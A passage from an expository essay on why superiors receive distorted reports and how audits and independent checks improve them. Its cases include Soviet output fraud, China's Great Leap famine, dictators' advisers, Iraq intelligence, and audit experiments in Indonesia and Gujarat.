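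The true figure is probably higher. The method can't detect a teacher who gives pupils extra time, and it missed many moderate cases when the researchers altered answer sheets to test it. Unusually good teaching seems unlikely to explain the sharp gains in suspicious classes, because pupils there lost most of those gains the next year, while pupils in classes with large gains and normal answers kept most of theirs.

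After the 1996 rules, cheating rose sharply, but only in classes with many low-achieving pupils. It was also less common where it was harder, such as in mixed classes that sat two different tests at once, and where many pupils' scores did not count. Teachers' general dishonesty would not explain why cheating varied with the rules. The case also supports the view that the career penalty matters more than the form of government, although the elected officials above these schools could at least let outsiders examine the answer sheets.

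### False accounting in Soviet factories and farms

Statistical tests identify suspicious figures but seldom show how people faked them. Soviet archives contain more detail, because investigators questioned those involved. Planners gave each enterprise an output target, and missing a month's target by one percentage point could cost a factory director a bonus worth 20 to 50% of his salary. Managers who fell short sometimes added nonexistent goods to their reports. The practice was common enough to have its own word, *pripiski*, or "add-ons".

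In *Forging Success*, Harrison (2010) studied summaries of 59 trials from 1946 and 1947, and 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 that Communist Party investigators considered proven. Where the records give a figure, the average fraud covered 25% of the planned output in the trials and 22% in the party's cases. Emigrants had told earlier researchers that small deceptions were everywhere but large ones were rare. Both accounts can be right, because Harrison's cases had been detected and were probably selected for their seriousness. He estimates that small frauds outnumbered the reported ones at least a hundredfold.

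A factory that claims to have delivered tanks it has not built should run into trouble with whoever was expecting them. Large frauds therefore needed *collusion*, an understanding between the person who checks and the person he checks to hide a fault from their common superior. In August 1943, a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its monthly target, but it did not reach that target until 15 September. The provincial party was supposed to guard the plan, but its reputation depended on local factories, so it encouraged the director to catch up quietly. The factory then falsely claimed to have met its September target on time too, and won third prize in a national competition. Workers who knew the prize was undeserved grumbled, which probably helped expose the fraud.

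In 1960, officials and farm managers in Ovruch, Ukraine, traded potatoes that were never delivered. The government had allowed farms to meet their targets with certificates promising potatoes the next spring. The local procurement office certified 2,000 tons and paid the farms 680,000 roubles, the state's buying price. In spring the farms had no potatoes to deliver, so they bought back the missing ones for 1.4 million roubles, the retail price. On paper, the farms had sold 2,000 tons, the office had bought and resold them at a profit, and everyone had met the plan. In fact, the farms had lost 720,000 roubles, and workers in eastern Ukraine went without the food.

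In such a case the two sets of books agree, so the director of the waterworks company would learn little by comparing them. A second report helps only if its writer would lose something by supporting the first.

Economists who studied the Soviet Union from abroad hoped that managers at least exaggerated output by the same proportion each year. Alec Nove argued in the 1950s that managers had no reason to cheat more in one year than another, so growth rates would be accurate even if output levels were not. If managers overstate output by 10% every year, true growth of 3% appears as 3%. But if the exaggeration rises from 5% one year to 10% the next, the same growth appears as 7.9%. The party cases Harrison studied peaked during the war, again just before Stalin's death in 1953, and most sharply in 1960. The average case was also larger in years with more cases. Harrison takes this as a sign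 that fraud itself came in waves, because a stricter search would have turned up smaller offences.

The wave of false reporting in 1960 followed Nikita Khrushchev's target of matching American meat consumption, which meant raising meat deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million within a few years. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief in Riazan province, made ambitious promises that Khrushchev praised in public, and other provinces copied him. Farms slaughtered their herds and even their horses. Officials counted some deliveries twice as the meat moved between provinces, and counted others before they happened. A single province could make up a shortfall by buying its neighbours' meat, but this stopped working when they all tried it. The meat did not reach the shops, Larionov shot himself, and the affair damaged Khrushchev too.

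Accuracy could be more dangerous still. In 1937, the regime disliked the results of its population census and executed the civil servants in charge, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*

### The Great Leap Forward famine

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. By then the state controlled nearly all food. It had merged farms into collectives and banned people from storing or selling grain privately. Peasants ate in communal kitchens and could not move elsewhere to look for food. If a harvest failed, only the government could make up the shortage.

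Wallace recounts that local officials earned praise for large harvests and reported more grain than they had. The government first announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, cut this to 250 million the following August, and later settled on about 200 million. Because it believed the claims, it went on taking its usual percentage of the reported harvest. Suppose a county harvests 100 tonnes, reports 150, and owes 30% to the state. The state takes 45 tonnes, which leaves the people who grew the grain with 55 tonnes instead of 70, over a fifth less.

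The 1959 harvest was poor across much of China. Around November the government collected grain as usual, to feed the cities, build up reserves and pay for imported industrial equipment. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes how local stores ran out early in 1960, and kitchens that survivors remembered as generous suddenly had nothing to serve. Deaths peaked that spring. To prevent them, the government in Beijing would have had to learn of the shortage and get grain back to the villages within about five months. Estimates of total deaths between 1959 and 1961 range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

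Mao had heard some of the truth before the worst of the famine. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign's exaggerations in a letter to him, and Mao dismissed him. After that, a provincial leader who admitted that his harvest had failed risked looking like Peng's ally. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, saw the hunger for himself when he visited villages in his home province in the spring of 1961, a year after deaths had peaked. China also lacked the free press that Amartya Sen credits with preventing famines in democracies.

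The government publicly blamed the weather. It also accused local leaders of misleading it about the harvest. That account was partly true, but it was convenient for the people who had set the targets and punished Peng.

### Three explanations for the deaths

James Kung and Shuo Chen emphasise ambition. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), they compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces whose leaders were alternate members, one rank lower. Alternates had more to gain from promotion, and they took more of the harvest. This explains why policy was harsher in some provinces than in others under the same central government. Meng and colleagues estimate that it accounts for about 16% of famine deaths. An ambitious leader could have taken too much grain even if everyone knew the size of the harvest, so Kung and Chen's explanation does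 not depend on Beijing being deceived.

Joseph Fan, Wei Xiong and Li-An Zhou instead treat the famine as a case of distorted information in a hierarchy, in which officials reported exaggerated yields to their superiors and the central government planned for grain that did not exist. Their account is best at explaining why the government kept collecting and exporting grain while the people who grew it starved. It is less good at explaining where people died, unless officials exaggerated most in the places that suffered most.

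Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state had taken its share, rural China still had almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass deaths. Too much procurement overall therefore can't explain the famine, and some places must have had far less food than others. The more productive places suffered most, although we would expect people there to have eaten best. In other years, death rates were no higher in productive regions than elsewhere.

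Their explanation is that the state fixed each region's quota in advance, using past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. The invented figures below show how this could have starved people in the more productive regions. The example has two regions with equal populations, and each region needs 55 units of food to survive.

| | Productive region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
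| Quota, fixed in advance | 100 | 20 |
| Actual harvest, 25% below expectations | 150 | 90 |
| Food left | 50 | 70 |

People starve in the productive region, although the two regions together have 120 units and need only 110. The state could have taken the same total without starving anyone by collecting 90 units from the productive region and 30 from the poor one, but it would have had to learn the true harvests and change its quotas before collecting the grain.

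Inflated statistics could have created a false link between high production and high mortality if officials had exaggerated most in the regions with the worst famine. Meng and colleagues therefore estimated harvests from weather, land and population instead of using the official figures for those years. Counties have no mortality records from the time, so they counted the people in the 1990 census who had been born around the famine. Fewer births and more infant deaths would leave fewer survivors. The link between high production and high mortality remained. They also found that deaths rose with the gap between a province's expected and actual harvest throughout the 1950s and 1960s, as expected if quotas were always rigid.

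Meng and colleagues roughly estimate that these rigid quotas caused 32 to 43% of famine deaths. Some of these deaths would have occurred even if every official had reported honestly, because the quotas did not respond to the harvest. But poor information also helps explain why the quotas were rigid. Meng and colleagues attribute the rigidity to a weak state and to political tensions that made communication difficult, and a government that expects false reports has a reason to rely on last year's figures. Exaggerated claims would also have raised the expectations used to set the next quotas.

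For that reason, it is hard to estimate what share of the deaths distorted reporting caused. Some of them are probably already counted in the estimates for ambition and rigid quotas. If those two estimates do not count any of the same deaths, they add up to 48 to 59% and leave 41 to 52% unexplained. False reports may account for much of this remainder, but so may the Great Leap's other policies, such as moving farm workers into industry.

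## How rulers and managers worsen their own information

The person who receives reports can affect their accuracy more than anyone who writes them, because he decides what happens to the writers. He can make his own information less accurate by punishing people who bring bad news, choosing loyal subordinates over able ones, or letting everyone know which answer he wants. After Mao dismissed Peng Dehuai for criticising inflated harvest claims, for example, other leaders had good reason to keep quiet about their own inflated claims.

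Punishment also changes the behaviour of people who only hear about it. In the earlier example, an engineer who faced a career penalty of k times his reported risk understated that risk by k/2. Suppose k is 0.2 across the waterworks company until the director demotes one engineer for an alarming report. If engineers at the other 624 field offices conclude that k is really 0.4, those who see a serious risk will understate it by 0.2 instead of 0.1.

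Leaders who reveal the answer they prefer can worsen their information even when nobody fears them. In Prendergast's model, the yes man repeats his boss's opinion once he knows it. On 21 February 2022, three days before invading Ukraine, Vladimir Putin asked his senior officials on television whether Russia should recognise two breakaway Ukrainian regions as independent. The head of foreign intelligence, Sergei Naryshkin, first suggested giving Western governments a last chance. Putin pressed him to speak plainly, and Naryshkin ended up supporting annexation, which Putin had not asked about. Putin can have learned little about Ukraine from this, although he may have wanted his officials' public commitment more than their advice.

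### The dictator's dilemma

Wintrobe (1998) points out in *The Dictator's Dilemma* that a dictator cannot tell whether people worship him sincerely or because he commands it. The Roman emperor Nero was most proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him all their prizes for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Wintrobe argues that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid, because frightened subjects hide their discontent.

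That conclusion needs more support, because secret police who frighten people into silence can also stop a revolt. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models both effects. In the model, a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both see how people behave in public, such as whether a crowd cheers. People always cheer a popular ruler, but they sometimes cheer an unpopular one out of fear, and do so more often in a more repressive state.

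The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising always saves him but is costly, though less so in a repressive state that already has the forces on its payroll. If he doesn't mobilise them, the opposition can challenge him, and wins if he is unpopular.

When the crowd boos, everyone knows that the ruler is unpopular, and he mobilises. The dilemma arises when the crowd cheers. In this illustration, holding power is worth 1, the ruler is 40% likely to be popular before anyone hears the crowd, and mounting a challenge reduces the opposition's payoff by 0.3. The opposition therefore challenges an unprotected ruler only if it thinks he is more than 30% likely to be unpopular.

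| Repression | Chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler | Cost of mobilising | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | What happens after cheers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.77 | He holds back and nobody challenges him |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 | He holds back and the opposition challenges him |
| Severe | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.43 | He mobilises and nobody challenges him |

The moderately repressive ruler could mobilise and guarantee himself a payoff of 0.4, but he prefers a 57% chance of keeping everything and a 43% chance of losing power. The severely repressive ruler knows even less about his popularity, but he can treat every cheering crowd as hostile. He survives, though 43% of the time he has used resources to stop a revolt that would have failed anyway.

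Wintrobe's dilemma therefore doesn't affect all dictators equally. Averaging over cheers and boos, the ruler can expect 0.62 under mild repression, 0.52 under moderate and 0.80 under severe. With these numbers, a dictator does best with a very strong police state if he can build one, and otherwise does better with a mild regime than a moderate one. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach and Luo, 2022), an earlier version of the argument, found that the dilemma disappears if the ruler can adjust punishments precisely enough to produce any level of self-censorship he wants.

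The model has no officials, so it describes how fear hides public opinion but not how subordinates misreport it. Its ruler also knows that some of the cheering may be false. Nero apparently did not, and a ruler who believes the applause is in more danger than the table indicates.

### How a managed election can help

Part of the moderately repressive ruler's problem is that his opponents don't believe the cheers either. Gehlbach and colleagues argue that he can persuade them with a *semi-competitive election*, which he manipulates but could still lose. With the numbers above, his best plan is to set the rules so that he always wins if he is popular and wins 57% of the time if he is not. A victory then raises the opposition's estimate of the chance that he is popular from 57% to 70%, just enough to deter them. This plan raises his chance of survival to 82%.

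A ruler can rig an election only so far before a victory stops convincing anyone, so he has to accept a real chance of defeat. Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile were both defeated this way. A severely repressive ruler would survive only 61% of the time if he relied on an election, so he mobilises instead. Other ways of controlling information have a similar limit. A censored newspaper, for example, has to print some unwelcome news for anyone to believe the rest.

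In this model the ruler benefits from an election because of what his opponents learn from it. The result comes too late to warn him, since he must decide whether to mobilise before he sees it. The published version, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2025), adds that managing information in this way can allow more repression. A ruler with limited means who holds no election may keep repression low enough for cheers to remain believable, whereas one who holds an election can frighten people more and still persuade the opposition that he is popular.

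Some autocrats cannot use this method or do not need it. Nicolae Ceausescu's Romania held elections with only one list of candidates, and Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that ideology and geopolitics kept such rulers from allowing real competition. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite their earlier finding with Sergei Guriev that the media are less free in dictatorships with more oil, while democracies show no such link. They argue that a ruler with oil money can survive being poorly informed, whereas a poorer one needs independent news to find out whether his bureaucrats are doing their jobs.

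### Loyal advisers and able ones

A ruler needs an adviser who can tell serious threats from trivial ones, but the same skill helps the adviser judge when he would gain by changing sides. In a model that Egorov and Sonin first published in 2011, the ruler faces a threat that is either weak or strong. Every adviser recognises a strong threat, but an incompetent adviser mistakes many weak threats for strong ones. The ruler falls only if the threat is strong and the adviser betrays him. The adviser collects a bribe if his betrayal succeeds and is punished if it fails.

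Suppose 80% of threats are weak and punishment is as bad as losing 10 million. An able adviser recognises 90% of weak threats, and a poor one recognises 25%.

| | Able adviser | Poor adviser |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per 100 threats | 8 | 60 |
| Chance that a threat he thinks is strong really is | 71% | 25% |
| Bribe above which betrayal pays | 4 million | 30 million |

An adviser who thinks a threat is strong betrays the ruler if the bribe times the chance of success exceeds the punishment times the chance of failure. The able adviser has a 0.71 chance of success and faces a punishment of 10 million, so he will accept any bribe above roughly 4 million. The poor adviser is no more principled, but he stays loyal because his judgement is so bad that the enemy he sided with would probably lose, and he would be punished.

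A ruler who chooses the poor adviser gets 52 more false alarms per 100 threats. Rewarding candour would not help, because this adviser already reports what he believes. The ruler could instead keep the able adviser and make the punishment for failed treason 7.5 times as severe, which would raise his price to 30 million as well. But the model leaves out that harsher punishment might make him afraid to report bad news.

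The problem is worse in a dictatorship because an overthrown ruler can't punish the traitor, whereas a company can write a contract that a court will enforce after its chief executive has gone. Egorov and Sonin see a possible parallel at Lehman Brothers, where Richard Fuld may have surrounded himself with incompetent loyalists after Goldman Sachs's board ousted its chief executive in 1999, though this is speculation about Fuld's motives. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of them also called their model a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often not for precise estimates.

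Chinese appointments fit the theory in part. Egorov and Sonin cite a study by Bai and Zhou which found that the Cultural Revolution purged the most competent members of the elite and replaced them with mediocre ones. Daniel Mattingly studied 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army and concluded that when rulers worry less about foreign threats and more about domestic ones, they favour politically loyal officers over those with combat experience, as we would expect if competence is more dangerous at home than abroad. However, another study found that after Mao the party avoided the trade-off between loyalty and competence by rotating officials between jobs and promoting them from within, while a fourth found that nepotism still mattered a lot at the very top. None of the four studies measured whether the loyal appointees' reports were less accurate.

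### Preference falsification

Even an honest and able adviser may be unable to predict a revolution. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains this with *preference falsification*, expressing a political preference in public that differs from the one you hold in private. In his model, people gain from being seen on a popular side but suffer for misrepresenting themselves. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is so small. Each person therefore switches sides in public once enough others have, and those who hate the government most switch first.

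Granovetter (1978) defined a person's *threshold* as the share of a group he must see join a riot before he will join it. Suppose ten people all privately want their ruler gone. One will protest alone, two will join once they see two protesters, and the other seven will join at three, four and so on up to nine. Only the first person protests, because everyone else needs to see at least two protesters, so the ruler looks secure.

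Then a policeman insults one of the two people who were waiting to see two protesters, and now she needs to see only one. She joins, which makes two. That brings in the other person who was waiting for two, then the person waiting for three, and so on until all ten are protesting. A secret ballot would have shown ten people against the ruler on both days. To foresee the revolt, his secret police would have had to know how brave each person was, and that one of them had become slightly braver.

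Revolutions also surprise people whom nobody is flattering, so flattery alone can't explain the surprise. In September 1977, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability and the Shah's position as very secure. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would manage to put it down. The Shah fled in January 1979. Early in 1917, Lenin said that men of his age would not live to see Russia's great explosion, which came within weeks. Kuran adds that such revolutions look inevitable afterwards because people then reveal grievances they had hidden, so historians tend to overestimate what a ruler could have known.

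### Ceausescu's last speech

Kuran later applied the theory to the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he argued that East Europeans had hidden their dislike of their governments and so misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

In December 1989, troops killed demonstrators in the Romanian city of Timisoara. According to *Romania*, a history of the revolution and its aftermath, the demonstrators had taken control of the city by 20 December, and the army had fraternised with them and withdrawn. Ceausescu was visiting Iran from 18 to 20 December. State media did not report the killings, but Romanians heard about them from Radio Free Europe, the country's most popular radio station.

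On 21 December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to condemn the unrest. Hall (2009) calls this rally his fatal mistake in *21 decembrie 1989*. In 1968 he had denounced the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in the same square, and tens of thousands had cheered. In 1989 the crowd jeered, and he looks shocked in the video. He and his wife were executed four days later.

The speech is good evidence that Ceausescu misjudged the crowd, but weaker evidence that his officials had withheld information from him. He knew about the Timisoara uprising, since he gave the speech to condemn it. Party officials had hastily assembled the crowd, so its presence wasn't evidence that people supported him, and he seems to have overlooked this. In the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, he would have known that he was taking a risk.

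He may also have misjudged the people around him. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* argues that middle-ranking party officials, retired generals and officers of the Securitate, his secret police, had been plotting for some time and took advantage of a spontaneous uprising. The army and, to a lesser degree, the Securitate fired on protesters until they realised that the regime was beyond saving. If that is right, soldiers had thresholds for abandoning the regime too, and a report on their loyalty that was accurate on the morning of the speech might have been out of date by evening.

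### Saddam Hussein's government

Historians rarely see a dictator's internal reports. After the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US military's Iraqi Perspectives Project collected hundreds of thousands of captured documents and interviewed dozens of Saddam Hussein's former ministers and generals. Kevin Woods and colleagues published the main findings in 2006.

Accounts of Saddam Hussein's rule show all three ways of damaging one's own information. In 1982, during a bad period of the war with Iran, Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice. The health minister suggested that he step down temporarily until peace came. Saddam had him taken away and killed. According to a relative who later became a minister himself, the others then unanimously insisted that Saddam stay. A captured general attributed to Saddam almost exactly the choice that Egorov and Sonin describe. He said Saddam had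 picked the commander of the Special Republican Guard, the force that protected him in Baghdad, partly because the man was neither clever enough to threaten him nor brave enough to join a plot.

General Raad al-Hamdani told interviewers that on 2 April 2003 he had warned that the main American attack was coming from the south. His superiors replied that Saddam considered the southern attack a trick and expected the real one from Jordan, to the west. American troops reached Baghdad from the south within days.

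These stories come from interviews, and defeated generals in American custody had good reason to blame their former ruler. The documents are better evidence because their writers did not expect Americans to read them, but they still need interpretation. At the end of March 2003, Saddam's office told the foreign minister to inform France and Russia that Iraq was winning and would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal. American tanks were then about a hundred miles from Baghdad. The document does not show whether Saddam believed this or was bluffing to get better terms.

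### Russia's war in Ukraine

Egorov and Sonin compare Putin to Ceausescu, writing that Putin apparently relied on inadequate intelligence about Ukraine's strength and the readiness of his own forces. Russia's failure to take Kyiv and its withdrawal from the area within weeks support this, but do not show who was at fault. Russian intelligence officers might have lied to Putin or shared his mistake, or he might have ignored accurate warnings.

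At the end of March 2022 the White House, citing declassified intelligence, said that Putin's advisers were misinforming him because they were afraid to tell him the truth. Jeremy Fleming, the head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said much the same. The Kremlin rejected the claim. The American and British governments were arming Ukraine and stood to gain if Putin distrusted his generals, and neither published the underlying evidence. The claim is plausible, but outsiders can't check it the way historians can check a captured Iraqi memorandum.

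On 20 November 2025, Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, told Putin that his troops had captured Kupiansk, a city in north-eastern Ukraine. Ukraine denied it. On 12 December President Volodymyr Zelensky released a video of himself at the sign on the edge of the city, and Ukrainian forces said they had retaken parts of it. The video makes complete Russian control hard to believe, though it doesn't show who held each district.

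It is less clear that Gerasimov deceived Putin. His report was meant for broadcast, so both men may have known it was exaggerated and wanted to impress Russian viewers or foreign negotiators. Or Gerasimov may have been repeating what field commanders told him. A commander who has announced a capture too early has a reason to order high-casualty attacks to make the claim true, so a false report can get soldiers killed even if nobody at the top believes it.

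### American intelligence on Iraqi weapons

An elected government made a comparable mistake about Iraq. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors from the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that the intelligence did not support most of the agencies' main conclusions.

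One important source was an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He later admitted he had invented them. American analysts relied on German summaries of his interviews. Some officers who doubted him say they passed on their doubts, but George Tenet, then director of the CIA, denied receiving them. This looks more like a warning getting lost in a long chain of managers than like subordinates fearing a dictator.

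Some disagreement reached the top. The State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its dissent on the nuclear programme in the classified estimate, and experts at the Energy Department thought the aluminium tubes central to the case were unsuitable for enriching uranium. The public version of the estimate left out many of the caveats.

A presidential commission reported in 2005 that it had found no case of officials pressuring analysts to change their conclusions. It also found that analysts worked in a climate that did not encourage them to question the accepted view. Analysts knew that the administration was considering war, so they could have guessed which answer it preferred without being told. The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, which limits what its finding about pressure can establish.

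The comparison shows that a government can be badly wrong about a question of war without killing anyone for bringing bad news. It can't show how much more often dictators are misled, since people study these cases because they went wrong, and captured archives come mostly from governments that lost. The errors also differed. Saddam's officials could see where the American tanks were but were afraid to contradict him, while American analysts were guessing about weapons they couldn't see but that Iraq had once had.

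The two countries differed most clearly in what the public could learn afterwards. Americans could read the dissent, the Senate committee's findings and the names of the agencies at fault while many of the officials responsible were still in office. Iraqis learned what their officials had told one another only after a foreign army captured the government's files. Publication did not guarantee punishment, however, and American voters re-elected President Bush four months after the committee's report.

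## Checking reports against independent measurements

The director of the waterworks company can learn about her stations without trusting the people who run them. She can send a surveyor who gains nothing from the result to measure the ground himself. She can't afford such an *independent measurement* at all 625 sites, so she has to hope that checking a few offices will keep the others honest.

### When lying stops paying

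Suppose a field office gains 10 from a false report and loses 100 if the surveyor exposes it. Its expected loss is the chance of detection times the penalty. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected loss is 5, which is less than the gain, so the office benefits from lying. Once the chance exceeds 10%, the expected loss is greater than the gain, so lying no longer benefits the office. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) traces this use of monitoring and punishment to fight corruption back at least to a 1974 paper by Gary Becker and George Stigler.

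The director could spend less on surveyors by raising the penalty. With a penalty of 1,000, a detection chance just above 1% is enough to deter lying. But surveyors make mistakes. Suppose they expose 15% of false reports and wrongly condemn 6% of honest ones. With a penalty of 100, an office expects to lose 6 if it reports honestly and 15 if it lies. The difference of 9 is less than the gain of 10 from lying. A penalty of 1,000 would again deter lying, but each honest office would then expect to lose 60.

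The chance of detection can also be much lower than the chance of a check. If a surveyor visits every site but can prove only one false report in twelve, the chance of detection is about 8%, which is too low when the penalty is 100.

### Certain audits of village roads

Olken tested the effect of more auditing in 608 villages on Java in 2003 and 2004. Each village was about to use a government grant, typically about $8,800, to surface a dirt road. Government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects. After the government awarded the grants but before building began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that auditors would definitely come.

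If money is stolen, the amount a village says it spent must be more than its road really cost. To measure the difference, engineers dug samples out of each finished road and estimated how much material it contained, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken also had test roads built without any theft to find out how much material is normally lost during construction.

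The audits reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such trials. The reduction came to about $750 on a typical grant, and the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* concluded that the audits were worth their cost.

Almost a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that were certain to face an audit. The auditors mostly found faulty procedures, which seldom prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. Officials were more likely to face shame, because the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, so some of them may have replaced one form of corruption with another.

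In some villages, Olken tried to get residents to monitor the spending. His team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for it, sometimes with anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending fell so little on average that the drop could have been chance. The invitations reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to watch, but not missing materials. The comment forms helped only where schools handed them out, because elsewhere village officials could direct them to their supporters.

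Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista reanalysed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* (2020) and found that these invitations and forms had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. People may stop watching once they believe that an official is doing it for them. If so, a director can't assume that a second check will add to the effect of the first. The evidence for this difference between villages is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the audits, because researchers who compare subgroups after an experiment are more likely to find patterns due to chance.

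### Who checks the checker

Many people considered the Indonesian audit agency corrupt too, and a corrupt auditor may take a share of the stolen money and approve the accounts. The audits in Java worked anyway, but a superior can't count on that.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper for his 1986 article, models this problem with a superior, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty, but the superior sees only that the worker has delivered them. The supervisor examines a sample and reports how many parts are faulty. He can hide faults but can't invent them, because the worker could challenge him.

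If the worker has no way to reward the supervisor, the superior can solve her problem by paying the supervisor a flat wage, which leaves him no reason to lie, and paying the worker less when the supervisor finds more faults. But if the two can make a secret deal, the worker shares what he gains from a clean report, and the supervisor always reports as few faults as he can. The worker then has no reason to be careful, the superior learns nothing from the reports, and she would do better not to employ the supervisor. Tirole calls this an extreme case. If the superior can later observe something about the quality of the parts, she can make the supervisor's pay depend on it.

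The person at the top can also reward the supervisor for revealing faults, but the reward must at least match what the worker would pay to hide them. If a reported fault would cost the worker 100, he will pay the supervisor up to 100 not to report it, so the reward must be at least 100.

The risk of bribery makes harsh penalties less attractive than they first seemed. A penalty of 1,000 lets the director of the waterworks company check fewer sites, but a guilty manager will then pay her inspector up to 1,000 to hide a fault, so she has to offer him as much to report it. Such a large reward would also tempt an inspector to threaten honest managers with invented faults, unless they could prove him wrong.

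The person at the top can lower the reward she pays a supervisor for honest reports by making bribery inconvenient. Cash is easy to trace, so Tirole expects most hidden payments to be favours. Workers can spare their foreman strikes and complaints, and a defence contractor can hire an official it used to deal with and claim it hired him for his talent. If a favour costs the worker 100 but the supervisor values it at only 40, a reward of 40 is enough to keep him honest.

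Favours of this kind depend on trust, which takes time to develop, so Tirole suggests moving supervisors often or using outsiders such as consultants, although outsiders are expensive and may get limited access to information. A supervisor who stays in one place is more likely to side with the worker than with his superior, because the worker knows what the supervisor saw and can tell whether he kept his promise, while the superior usually can't. Tirole's evidence is mostly anecdotal, including a sociologist's account of French foremen who protected their workers. He also admits that creating a special police force to check the police leaves open who would check that force.

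### Changing how auditors get their work

An auditor can have a reason to hide faults even if nobody bribes him, because his client can hire someone else next year. In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its pollution. On paper, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the firm's licence for inaccurate reports.

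*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. It estimated that an honest audit would cost about 40,000 for a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample. Many auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers and the state regulator ran a two-year experiment on all 473 factories subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for a new system, which assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges that never audited these factories repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half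 received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit.

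| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Colleges' readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor has no reason to make a clean factory look dirtier, but writing down a figure just below the limit is cheaper than taking a measurement.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories they audited under the new one, so the new system did not work merely by attracting more honest firms.

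The experiment also counts against the more pessimistic view that auditors who are close to their clients can't be impartial whatever their incentives. However, it is not a clean test of that view, because assigning auditors at random also made them less close to their clients.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison. A higher fee alone would probably have done little, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money or share it with his client.

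About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Factories in the new system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because they released less into water. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers tentatively valued the benefits at $7,300 per factory, compared with costs of $1,300.

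Most other audit markets still work like Gujarat's old system. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the company under audit hires its own auditor. They cite similar evidence from credit ratings, where companies that issue bonds often pay for their own rating. One study compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies, and found a bigger gap where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Three former heads of the American securities regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did not require it. Frequent changes also have a drawback, because a new auditor needs time to learn a complicated company's books.

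### Sending readings straight to the centre

A superior can also take people out of the reporting chain. Until 2012, local environmental bureaus in China collected air-pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. The government then connected monitoring stations to a network that sends readings every hour to Beijing and the public. A daily average now required 20 hours of measurements instead of 12, which made it harder for a city to discard the worst hours. The equipment for measuring PM10 particles stayed the same, so a jump in PM10 readings on the day of the change could not come from better instruments.

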